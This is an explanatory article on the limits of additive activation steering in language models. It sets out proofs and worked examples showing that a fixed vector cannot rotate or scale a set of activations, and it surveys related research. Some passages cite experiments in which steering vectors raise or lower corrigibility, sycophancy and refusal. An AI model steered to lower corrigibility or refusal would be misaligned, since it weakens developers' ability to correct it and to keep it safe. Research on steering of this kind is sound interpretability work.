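# Limits of additive activation steering: when an edit must rotate or scale representations

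## Activations, steering vectors and affine maps

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. The usual edit adds one fixed vector to the activations at some layer. For example, adding a vector associated with refusing requests tends to make the model refuse more, and subtracting it tends to make the model refuse less. This takes little compute and works for many behaviours. However, a fixed vector shifts all activations at that layer by the same amount, so it cannot rotate, stretch or shrink the set of activations as a whole. Researchers have built more complex edits that can, but they take more compute.

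### What a layer reads and writes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one at a given layer by a vector of d numbers, called its activation. This vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token, then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes a result, and writes by adding that result back to the stream. At any depth, the activation is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

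The size d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The coordinates have no fixed meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But rotating the activations at one layer without adjusting the later matrices is a real edit, because those matrices then receive different inputs.

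Between the stream and each read there is usually a normalisation step. The common one is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a simpler replacement for the older LayerNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d), and coordinate i becomes gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h).

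LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, a step RMSNorm skips. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d, so dividing h by it gives every vector the same length before the gains are applied. Doubling an activation therefore doesn't change the next layer's normalized input. However, later layers' outputs have less effect, because they are the usual size but are added to a residual stream vector twice as long. Adding a vector to the activation generally does change the next layer's normalized input.

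### Making and adding a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a single layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt. They tested one vector, which contrasted "weddings" with a blank, on GPT-2-XL, whose residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. At the best layer, the vector raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

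A single pair of prompts carries a lot of accident with it. Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean of the differences at that letter, which is the same as the difference of the two means:

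v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

The edit is then h → h + cv, at every token after the user's prompt, where c is the steering coefficient. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to let developers change the model) with c = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and c = −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. Larger coefficients made the model's free-form text worse. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in newer models, where a larger coefficient strengthens the pull towards the target concept but reduces coherence.

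Suppose that in a toy model with d = 3, two texts with the behaviour give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two texts without it give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3). The means are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and their difference is v = (3, 0, −1). Adding v with c = 1 moves a new activation h = (2, 2, 1) to (5, 2, 0) and a different activation, (0, 4, 2), to (3, 4, 1). The difference between these two activations is (2, −2, −1) both before and after the edit.

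RMSNorm rescales the edited activation before the next layer receives it. With all gains at 1, the next layer would have received h as roughly (1.15, 1.15, 0.58). After the edit, it receives (1.61, 0.64, 0). The second coordinate has nearly halved, although v is zero there, because RMSNorm divides the longer vector by a larger number. A large steering vector therefore shrinks the rest of the activation, which is one plausible reason why large coefficients damage text.

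### Concepts as directions

Additive steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The intuition predates transformers. In word embeddings from 2013, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one displacement stood for gender. If a concept is a direction, and the distance along it records how strongly the concept is present, then adding more of that direction should strengthen the concept. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that early steering methods started from this assumption, and it lists addition as the most popular steering function.

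*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a non-linear feature was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, since a concept can look non-linear merely because the experimenter has defined it the wrong way. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small network on games of Othello and then fitted linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation) to find the colour of each stone on the board. These probes were only 62–75% accurate,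 but probes for whether a stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, or that adding a vector will change it. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, reply that steering needs only approximate linearity, stable enough for an intervention to work. That seems to explain why addition so often succeeds, but it does not help predict where addition will fail. Results vary with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026).

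Addition also has mathematical support. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, out of a much wider class of edits, adding the difference between two groups' means is the one that matches the first group's mean to the second's while changing its activations least, measured by average squared distance. If matching the means is the only goal, a more complex edit has no advantage by this measure. The result applies to an edit that changes only the first group, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition shifts every activation after the prompt, including those that already show the behaviour. It also leaves open whether matching the means is enough.

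Researchers adopted the difference of means in practice because it is quick to compute and needs no training. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on one GPU. The method has hardly changed since. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still calls the difference of means a widely used estimator, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) computes it from whole contrasting responses.

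### Affine maps

Singh and colleagues searched the wider class of affine maps. An affine map replaces h with Wh + b, where W is a d × d matrix and b is a vector, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. A shift is an affine map in which W is the identity matrix I, which leaves h unchanged, and b is the steering vector times its coefficient. Xu and colleagues use the same formula to compare steering with fine-tuning. They treat a steering vector as a change to b alone, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, as a change to W.

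Two dimensions are enough to show what W can do. The table applies six edits to the activation (3, 4), whose norm is 5.

| Edit | Rows of W | b | (3, 4) goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Scaling the whole activation by 2 | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (6, 8) |
| Scaling by 2 along the first axis | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Projection that removes the first axis | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
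| Reflection that flips the first axis | (−1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−3, 4) |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, −1) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−4, 3) |

The matrix for a rotation by angle θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). In a real model, the rotation usually acts in one chosen plane of the d-dimensional space and leaves everything perpendicular to that plane unchanged, as in *Selective Steering* (2026).

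Concept directions seldom line up with an axis, but the middle rows of the table carry over to any direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 along the concept, and let u·h be the component of h along it. The edit

h → h + (k − 1)(u·h)u

multiplies that component by k and touches nothing else. Setting k = 2 doubles the concept's component, k = 0 removes it (the projection), and k = −1 reflects it. In each case the distance an activation moves depends on how much of the direction it already had. A shift takes no account of that, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names as a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition: the model's behaviour after steering depends partly on where the activation happened to start.

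The word "direction" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a vector or only the line the vector lies on. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment on refusal in which researchers added a difference-of-means vector to activations and, separately, projected the same vector out. The vector's length matters when it is added, but projecting it out depends only on its line. Both edits changed refusal, but they are different maps, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

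The maps also differ in what they preserve. Any invertible affine map keeps straight lines straight, though it may change lengths and angles. Scaling the whole activation preserves angles. Rotations, reflections and shifts also preserve distances between activations, but a shift can change each activation's norm. In the table, the shift raises the norm from 5 to about 6.4, while the rotation leaves it at 5.

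### Mean, covariance and rank

To judge whether an edit worked, we need to describe a whole set of activations, mostly by its mean and covariance. The mean is the set's centre. The covariance is a d × d matrix that records the spread around the centre. Its diagonal entries measure how widely each coordinate varies, and the others show whether two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

In the toy model above, the two activations with the behaviour, (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), differ along the direction (1, 0, −1), while the two without it differ along (0, 1, −1). Adding v to the second pair gives (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), whose mean is (4, 1, 1), exactly the target mean. The shifted pair also has the same spread as the target pair, but it still lies along its original direction, at 60° to the target direction. Matching the two pairs requires a rotation about the mean, which no choice of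 v can produce.

The rank of a set of activations is the number of dimensions that the differences between its members span. Each pair in the example has rank 1 because its two points differ along a single line. A set is full-rank when these differences span all d dimensions. This requires at least d + 1 activations, so the differences between 300 activations from GPT-2-XL can span at most 299 of its 1,600 dimensions. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs span. The projection in the table has rank 1 because all its outputs lie on one line. In a low-rank edit, W differs from the identity in only r directions, where r is much smaller than d.

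### The order of work

The first step in designing an edit is to write down the map that the desired behaviour requires. Increasing a trait on all inputs requires moving the mean activation, and a shift is the natural candidate. Removing a concept wherever it occurs requires a projection, because the amount to subtract differs between activations. If the model represents the days of the week in a circle, moving each day to the next requires a rotation, because no single vector leads from every day to its successor.

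The next step is to test whether a shift works well enough anyway, using prompts that were not used to make the vector and scoring text quality as well as the behaviour. A shift sometimes works even when the geometry gives little reason to expect it. If it fails, the next edit to try is the one with the fewest parameters that supplies the missing property. In GPT-2-XL, a shift has 1,600 parameters, scaling along one direction has 1,601 (the direction and the factor), and a rotation in one plane has about 3,200. A full affine map has 2,561,600, all of which must be estimated from data.

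## Why adding a fixed vector cannot rotate or scale

It takes only a few lines of algebra to prove that a shift cannot rotate or scale a set of activations. The result is exact at the edited layer, but later layers are nonlinear, so the shift can have effects there that resemble a rotation or a scaling.

### When a shift and an affine map agree

Suppose an affine map and a shift give the same result on every activation h in some set:

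Wh + b = h + v.

Write this equation for two activations, h₁ and h₂, and subtract one from the other. The constants b and v cancel, leaving

(W − I)(h₁ − h₂) = 0.

So W leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged. If the set is full-rank, these differences span all d dimensions, so W = I and b = v, and the affine map is itself a shift. A rotation by a non-zero angle or a scaling by a factor other than 1 has W ≠ I, so no shift can reproduce it on a full-rank set.

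On a set of activations of lower rank, a shift can match another map W if W leaves every difference between those activations unchanged. For example, (0, 4), (1, 4) and (3, 4) differ only in their first coordinate, so doubling the second coordinate and adding (0, 4) both send them to (0, 8), (1, 8) and (3, 8). The two edits give different results on a new activation such as (3, 5), which doubling sends to (3, 10) and the shift sends to (3, 9).

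In practice, samples are often smaller than d. In the earlier example of 300 activations from GPT-2-XL, W could act arbitrarily on at least 1,301 dimensions and still match a shift on the whole sample. A shift that works on the prompts used to compute it may therefore fail on new ones.

### How far the best shift misses

A shift that cannot reproduce an edit exactly may still come close. Let the target edit be h → Wh + b, and let the activations have mean μ and covariance Σ. For an activation h, the gap between the target and the shifted activation h + v is

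[(W − I)μ + b − v] + (W − I)(h − μ).

The part in square brackets is the same for every activation, while the rest varies and averages to zero. The average squared gap is therefore the squared length of the bracket plus tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ), where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The steering vector appears only in the bracket, and v = (W − I)μ + b makes the bracket zero. The error of the best possible shift is what remains:

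tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ).

For example, the four activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have mean zero and variance ½ in each coordinate, so Σ = ½I. A 90° rotation sends each activation to the next one. W − I then has rows (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the formula gives an error of 2, the squared distance between neighbouring points. The best shift is v = 0. Any vector that brings (1, 0) closer to its target takes (−1, 0) further from its own by at least as much. The difference-of-means method would also return the zero vector, because the rotation leaves the mean unchanged.

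Doubling these activations has the same best shift, v = 0, with an error of 1. The formula simplifies for the common edits:

| Target edit | Error of the best shift | On the four activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by θ in one plane | 2(1 − cos θ) × variance in that plane | 2 for 90°, 0.03 for 10° |
| Scaling the whole activation by k | (k − 1)² × total variance | 1 for k = 2 |
| Scaling by k along one direction | (k − 1)² × variance along that direction | 0.5 for k = 2 |

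The error depends on the data as well as the edit. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, scaling along it moves them all by nearly the same amount, so adding a fixed vector works almost as well.

A fixed shift can leave a small relative error even though it doesn't rotate the points at all. If we add (10, 0) to each of the four activations, they form a cluster far from the origin. Rotating this cluster by 90° about the origin moves the points by an average squared distance of 202. The shift (−10, 10) moves the cluster's centre to the right place and leaves an average squared error of only 2, so it accounts for 99% of the squared movement. But that error is the same as it was for the original activations, because the points within the cluster have not turned. The shift is therefore nearly perfect if the behaviour depends on where the cluster is, but useless if the behaviour depends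 on how the points are arranged inside it.

### What a shift preserves

Adding the same vector to every activation preserves the distances between activations and their covariance Σ, whereas an affine map with matrix W generally changes the covariance to WΣWᵀ. The shift still changes norms and angles measured from the origin, so it also changes the concept score, which is the cosine between an activation and a concept's direction.

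Adding a fixed vector also preserves linear separability. If a linear classifier separates two groups by testing whether w·h > t, then after v is added to every activation, the same classifier with threshold t + w·v separates them just as well. Shifting both groups by v therefore cannot prevent a classifier trained on the edited activations from detecting a concept. It can change the output of a classifier that keeps its old threshold, and later layers keep their old thresholds, which is one way to understand why steering works.

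Adding a fixed vector cannot change the covariance of the activations. It also cannot produce some edits that leave the covariance unchanged. For example, rotating the four activations by 90° moves every one of them but produces the same set of four points, so the mean and covariance stay the same. Comparing means and covariances would therefore miss this edit, and detecting it requires comparing each activation with its own target.

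### The case for shifts: matching two means

The best argument for addition is the mean-matching theorem from Singh and colleagues (Proposition 4.1). The smallest affine edit that moves the mean of one group of activations, μ₁, to the mean of a second group, μ₂, is h → h + (μ₂ − μ₁).

The calculation from the error formula also proves this theorem. If an affine map takes the first group's mean to μ₂, its average squared movement is

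|μ₂ − μ₁|² + tr((W − I)Σ₁(W − I)ᵀ),

where Σ₁ is the first group's covariance. The requirement that the means match fixes the first term. The second term is never negative, and it is zero when W = I. So the quantity that measured a shift's error when the target was a rotation now measures unnecessary movement, because the only target is the mean. Whether a shift is optimal or inadequate depends on which of these two problems one is trying to solve.

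Singh and colleagues derive the result with calculus, which gives the condition WΣ₁ = Σ₁. If Σ₁ has full rank, W = I is the only solution. Otherwise, the solutions are W = I + X(I − P), where P projects onto the directions in which the first group varies and X is any matrix. Their appendix gives the product as (I − P)X, which violates the condition for some X, so implementations of the low-rank case should use X(I − P) instead.

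Once the means match, no linear classifier can tell the groups apart better than chance. But a non-linear classifier can still use differences in covariance and finer details of shape, which remain unmatched. In the toy model of the previous section, the shift carried one pair of activations to (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), while the target pair was (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0). The line segments joining the points within each pair cross at (4, 1, 1), so no plane separates the pairs. A non-linear classifier can separate them perfectly using the squared distance of the first coordinate from 4, which is 0 for the shifted pair and 1 for the target pair. Later layers of a transformer are non-linear and could compute something similar. Matching the covariances as well requires a full matrix W.

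The theorem also assumes that we can tell which activations belong to the first group. In GPT-2 large, Singh and colleagues lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.25 to 0.16 by adding the difference of means only to activations classed as toxic. Adding it to every activation, an edit the theorem doesn't cover, lowered the probability further, to 0.11. This edit slightly raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) on ordinary encyclopedia articles, from 22.7 to 23.7.

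### What normalisation does to a shift

The analysis so far covers the residual stream at the point of the edit. The next layer normalises its input, which removes the activation's length and keeps its direction. Length also seems to matter less than direction for what the model does. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), changing length at a fixed angle hardly affected task scores, though it did affect fluency. If direction matters most, the relevant effect of a shift is the angle by which it turns each activation.

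Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, derive this angle. Let α be the length of the added vector, d the vector of length 1 that points the same way, and h⊥ the part of h perpendicular to it. After the shift, the angle θ between the activation and d satisfies

tan θ = |h⊥| / (h·d + α).

The table applies the formula to v = (5, 0).

| Activation | Angle to v before | Angle to v after | Turn |
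|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 53.1° | 26.6° | 26.6° clockwise |
| (−3, 4) | 126.9° | 63.4° | 63.4° clockwise |
| (30, 40) | 53.1° | 48.8° | 4.3° clockwise |
| (3, −4) | 53.1° | 26.6° | 26.6° anticlockwise |

Adding v turns each activation towards v but never past it, however large the coefficient. Without steering, the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) are identical after normalisation, but adding the same vector to both turns the shorter one six times as far. Vu and Nguyen found that activation norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tend to grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient that works at an early layer may have little effect at a late one.

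Vu and Nguyen describe addition as a special case of rotation, limited to angles below 180°, and *ORBIT* (2026) describes it as approximately a small-angle rotation when the norm stays fixed. Both descriptions hold for each activation individually. But rotating the whole set turns all activations in a plane by the same angle and in the same direction, and the table shows that adding a fixed vector does not.

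Normalising after adding v does not fix this, whatever v is. Suppose the set contains an activation h and its opposite −h, and we want the edit to turn them to the directions of Rh and −Rh, where R is a rotation. Then h + v = aRh and −h + v = −bRh for some positive numbers a and b. Subtracting gives 2h = (a + b)Rh, so Rh points the same way as h, which means R leaves h unchanged. Activations that all point in roughly the same direction are easier to handle, because a shift can turn them by similar small angles.

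A shift followed by normalisation can also change how far apart activations are, which a shift alone never does. The activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) are 73.7° apart. After adding (5, 0) they are 36.9° apart, and after adding (50, 0) only about half a degree. A large steering vector therefore gives the next layer almost the same activation for different inputs. A shift towards the origin has the opposite effect. For example, (30, 40) and (40, 30) are 16.3° apart, but subtracting (30, 30) leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0), which are 90° apart. So a shift can strengthen or weaken the differences between inputs that reach the next layer, but it gives little control over which differences change, because one vector determines all of them.

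### How later layers transform an added vector

After the first normalisation, the added vector passes through many more layers. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) measured its effect on later activations in Gemma 2 9B, one of several models they had fine-tuned to report when someone adds a concept vector to their activations. They added a vector v at layer 28 of 42, at the last token of the prompt, and recorded how much the activation at layer 41 changed compared with an unedited run. They then fitted three formulas that predict this change from v, and tested them on 28 held-out concepts.

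| Predicted change at layer 41 | Cosine with the actual change |
|---|---|
| Av + b (affine) | 0.85 |
| βv (scaling only) | 0.44 |
| b (the same vector for every concept) | 0.31 |

The later layers therefore rotate the added vector as well as amplifying it, and an affine map predicts the new direction fairly well. The predicted change also had nearly the same effect on behaviour. Adding it directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 when the original vector was added at layer 28 and passed through the layers between. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326. The affine pattern is not just a product of the fine-tuning, since an affine fit to the original Gemma reached a cosine of 0.79.

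These numbers measure how the change at layer 41 depends on the vector added at layer 28, not how it depends on the activation being edited, so they aren't evidence that steering requires an affine edit. For any one steering vector v, Av + b is a single fixed vector. If the fit were perfect, adding v at layer 28 would therefore shift every activation at layer 41 by that same fixed vector, in a new direction.

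The fit is also less reliable than it looks. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted A, which has millions of entries, using only 140 concepts. These determine A's effect in at most 140 of the model's several thousand dimensions, so the result may not extend to vectors unlike those in the sample. The constant b also cannot be part of the true relationship, because adding a zero vector changes nothing. The shift-only score of 0.31 is puzzling because the least-squares choice of b is the average change over the training concepts, and elsewhere the paper reports a cosine of about 0.75 between that average and the changes for held-out concepts.

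*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as a difference-of-means shift. Prompts form a countable set, so the activations they produce have gaps between them, and a shift almost always lands in a gap. The theorem rules out only an exact match, and a near match might have much the same effect on the output. It is also no reason to prefer a rotation or a scaling, since these would normally land in the gaps too.

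### Shifts at many layers

A steering vector acts as a change to a layer's bias (the constant that the layer adds to its output), so shifting the activations at every layer changes a network's biases and leaves its weights alone. If the layers in between were linear, these shifts would have the same effect as a single shift. Adding v₁, multiplying by a matrix M and then adding v₂ turns h into Mh + Mv₁ + v₂, which is the same as adding the single vector Mv₁ + v₂ after M. Any extra power from using many shifts comes from the non-linear steps between them.

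Those steps can make a large difference. Suppose two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, both receive a number x between 0 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. With both biases at zero, the result is 2x. Lowering the second bias to −1 makes that unit always output zero, so the result is x. Changing one bias has therefore scaled the network's output by one half.

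*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general theorem. It considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose weights are random and frozen and whose hidden biases are trained. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability some choice of biases approximates any given continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. This works because a very wide random layer is likely to contain a small set of units that already computes roughly the right function, and the biases can switch off the others. The theorem also covers networks that add the hidden layer's output back to its input, as transformers do.

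In their experiments, they trained a network with 32,000 hidden units on seven image-classification tasks, keeping its random weights fixed and learning a separate set of biases for each task. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which had roughly 25 million trained parameters.

So there is no general theorem that bias changes, and hence shifts, are too weak to produce a given behaviour. But this result gives only limited support for steering. The proof requires enormous hidden layers, far wider than the experiments did, and Williams and colleagues present it only as showing that suitable biases exist. It also assumes that each hidden unit's bias can change independently. A steering vector v added to the residual stream reaches a hidden layer with input matrix B as Bv, which changes all the hidden biases together. Since v has only d entries and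 hidden layers usually have several times d units, a steering vector cannot produce most combinations of units switched on and off.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence from real language models in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They froze all the weights, added one vector at the end of every layer, and trained these vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They compared the result with LoRA and with training the whole model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of their runs on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder problems).

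| Model | Trained on / tested on | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K / GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH / MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K / GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH / GSM8K | 1.1 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH / MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |

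Fixed vectors recovered most of the gain from full training in every run and sometimes exceeded it. Some of the largest gains are probably less impressive than they look, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box, which an untrained model may not do. Where the vectors fell short, by up to 7 points, LoRA usually closed most of the gap. Sinii and colleagues think this is because what LoRA adds depends on the activation. That is plausible, but LoRA also trains more parameters, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

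*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports activation edits that come within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. These edits are mostly functions of the activation, so the result is not further support for fixed shifts. The paper's analysis suggests why depending on the activation helps. A small change ΔW to a layer's weights changes what its units receive by (ΔW)h, which varies with h. An activation edit that imitates this change must also vary with h, which a fixed vector cannot do.

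### Prefix tuning as an added bias

Prefix tuning is a method of adapting a model by placing a few trained vectors in front of the input at every layer, where the real tokens can attend to them. It resembles steering because the model's weights stay fixed and the prefix is the same for every input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, work out what a prefix of one vector does to an attention head. If the head's output at some position was t, and that position now gives a share a of its attention to the prefix, the output becomes

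(1 − a)t + ap,

where p is a vector that depends only on the prefix. So the prefix adds a vector in a fixed direction and shrinks the original output. This is slightly more than a shift, because a varies with the input. With several prefix vectors the added direction can vary as well, which is why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the biases as query-dependent. In the models that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the mixture of prefix vectors stayed nearly constant across inputs.

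A prefix cannot change how a head divides its remaining attention among the real tokens. Petrov and colleagues showed the effect of this limit in a one-layer transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning scored 0%. When a model had already learned both orders and two other tasks, a prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper model could also combine two tasks it had learned, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a new task that required counting how often each digit occurs.

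The restriction on shifts is slightly different. Before normalisation and position encoding, an attention head scores a pair of tokens by xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where xᵢ is the token that attends, xⱼ is the token it attends to and H is a fixed matrix. Adding v to every token adds three terms to this score, but two of them are the same for every j and cancel when the head turns scores into shares of attention. The remaining term, vᵀHxⱼ, makes every token attend more to the same tokens. For example, a shift could make every token attend more to large digits, but making one token attend more to large digits and another to small ones would require a change to H. Petrov and colleagues find a similar limit on how a prefix in one layer affects attention in the next.

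The sorting experiment and the mathematics results are compatible if fixed vectors mainly select or strengthen abilities that a model already has. This is only a tendency, because what a prefix can do depends on the model's weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, later argued that prefixes can produce a very wide range of behaviour in some pretrained models. However, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot memorise some small datasets through a trained prompt. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), trained prefixes could steer even networks with random weights, but when a network had learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, no prefix could make it an optimal predictor for a mixture of two coins.

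## Which behaviours need more than a shift

We can tell which map a behaviour requires from the differences between the starting and target activations. The table lists these differences for seven kinds of behaviour, and only the first has the same difference for every input. Single numbers are components along a concept's direction, and pairs are coordinates in a plane.

| Behaviour | Before → after | Differences | Simplest affine edit |
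|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a tendency everywhere | 1, 4, 9 → 4, 7, 12 | 3, 3, 3 | Shift |
| Bring every input to the same level | 1, 4, 9 → 5, 5, 5 | 4, 1, −4 | Projection plus shift |
| Strengthen a concept only where it is present | 0, 0, 6 → 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 6 | Scaling along one direction |
| Make two groups indistinguishable | 1, 3 and 7, 9 → 5, 5 and 5, 5 | 4, 2 and −2, −4 | Contraction of one direction to a point |
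| Swap two concepts | (5, 1), (2, 7) → (1, 5), (7, 2) | (−4, 4), (5, −5) | Reflection |
| Move two days ahead | (1, 0), (−0.90, −0.43) → (−0.22, 0.97), (0.62, −0.78) | (−1.22, 0.97), (1.52, −0.35) | Rotation by about 103° |
| Apply a relation, such as country to capital | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) → (3, 2), (4, 0), (4, 4) | (2, 2), (4, −1), (2, 3) | General affine map |

The table shows what follows arithmetically if activations start and end in positions like those listed. Experiments are needed to show whether a real model's activations do. Several experiments have examined this for cyclic concepts and relations, and their results are less simple than the table suggests. The other rows are supported here only by the arithmetic.

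### Changes along one direction

Steering vectors are usually used for the task in the first row, which Wehner and colleagues describe as modulating the intensity of a concept. A shift is enough if the goal is only to increase that intensity and it doesn't matter that some inputs end up with a higher intensity than others.

It is not fine if every input should reach the same level, for example if a model should be equally formal whatever the tone of the prompt. The input at 9 has to come down while the input at 1 goes up. The best shift adds ⅓ and leaves an average squared error of 10.9, the variance of the original components. With u as the vector of length 1 along the concept, the edit that works is

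h → h − (u·h)u + 5u,

which removes the old component and writes in a 5. For any single input this is still an addition, but the amount added depends on the input.

A shift also cannot strengthen a concept only where it is present, because it changes every input by the same amount. Suppose three inputs have components of 0, 0 and 6 along the concept's direction, and the goal is 0, 0 and 12. Adding 6 gives the right value for the third input but introduces the concept into the other two. The best compromise, adding 2, gets all three wrong. Doubling the component gives the correct result, provided that a component of zero means the concept is absent. If inputs without the concept instead have a component of 10, doubling would move them to 20. The edit must then double each input's distance from 10, so that 10, 10 and 16 become 10, 10 and 22. This requires adding a constant as well as scaling.

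Some goals along one direction cannot be met by any affine map. For example, raising every input to at least 5 takes 1, 4 and 9 to 5, 5 and 9. An affine map that sends both 1 and 4 to 5 sends every input to 5, so this edit needs a condition that leaves inputs above 5 unchanged.

To make two groups indistinguishable, one edit has to act on both. It sends their means, μ₁ and μ₂, to Wμ₁ + b and Wμ₂ + b, and these are equal only if

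W(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0.

So W must map the difference between the means to zero. Shifts, rotations and reflections can't do this because they preserve the distance between the means. A partial contraction isn't enough either. If one group is at 1 and 3 and the other is at 7 and 9, halving every distance from 5 moves the first group to 3 and 4 and the second to 6 and 7, and a threshold at 5 still separates them. The mean-matching theorem is exempt from this requirement only because its edit applies to just one group.

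### Swaps and cycles

Swapping two concepts means that an activation with a lot of the first and little of the second should end up the other way round. In the table, the two activations have to move in opposite directions, so any shift that helps one hurts the other. If u₁ and u₂ are vectors of length 1 along the two concepts, and w is their difference u₁ − u₂ rescaled to length 1, the swap is

h → h − 2(w·h)w.

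This reflection swaps the two components even if the concept directions are not perpendicular. A 90° rotation does not swap them, because it takes (5, 1) to (−1, 5) instead of (1, 5).

For the weekday example, suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle. Neighbouring days are then 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart, and "two days later" is a turn of about 103°. The table shows Monday moving to Wednesday and Friday moving to Sunday. Adding Monday's difference to Friday instead gives (−2.12, 0.54), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any day and closest in angle to Thursday. As with the 90° rotation in the previous section, the best single shift is zero.

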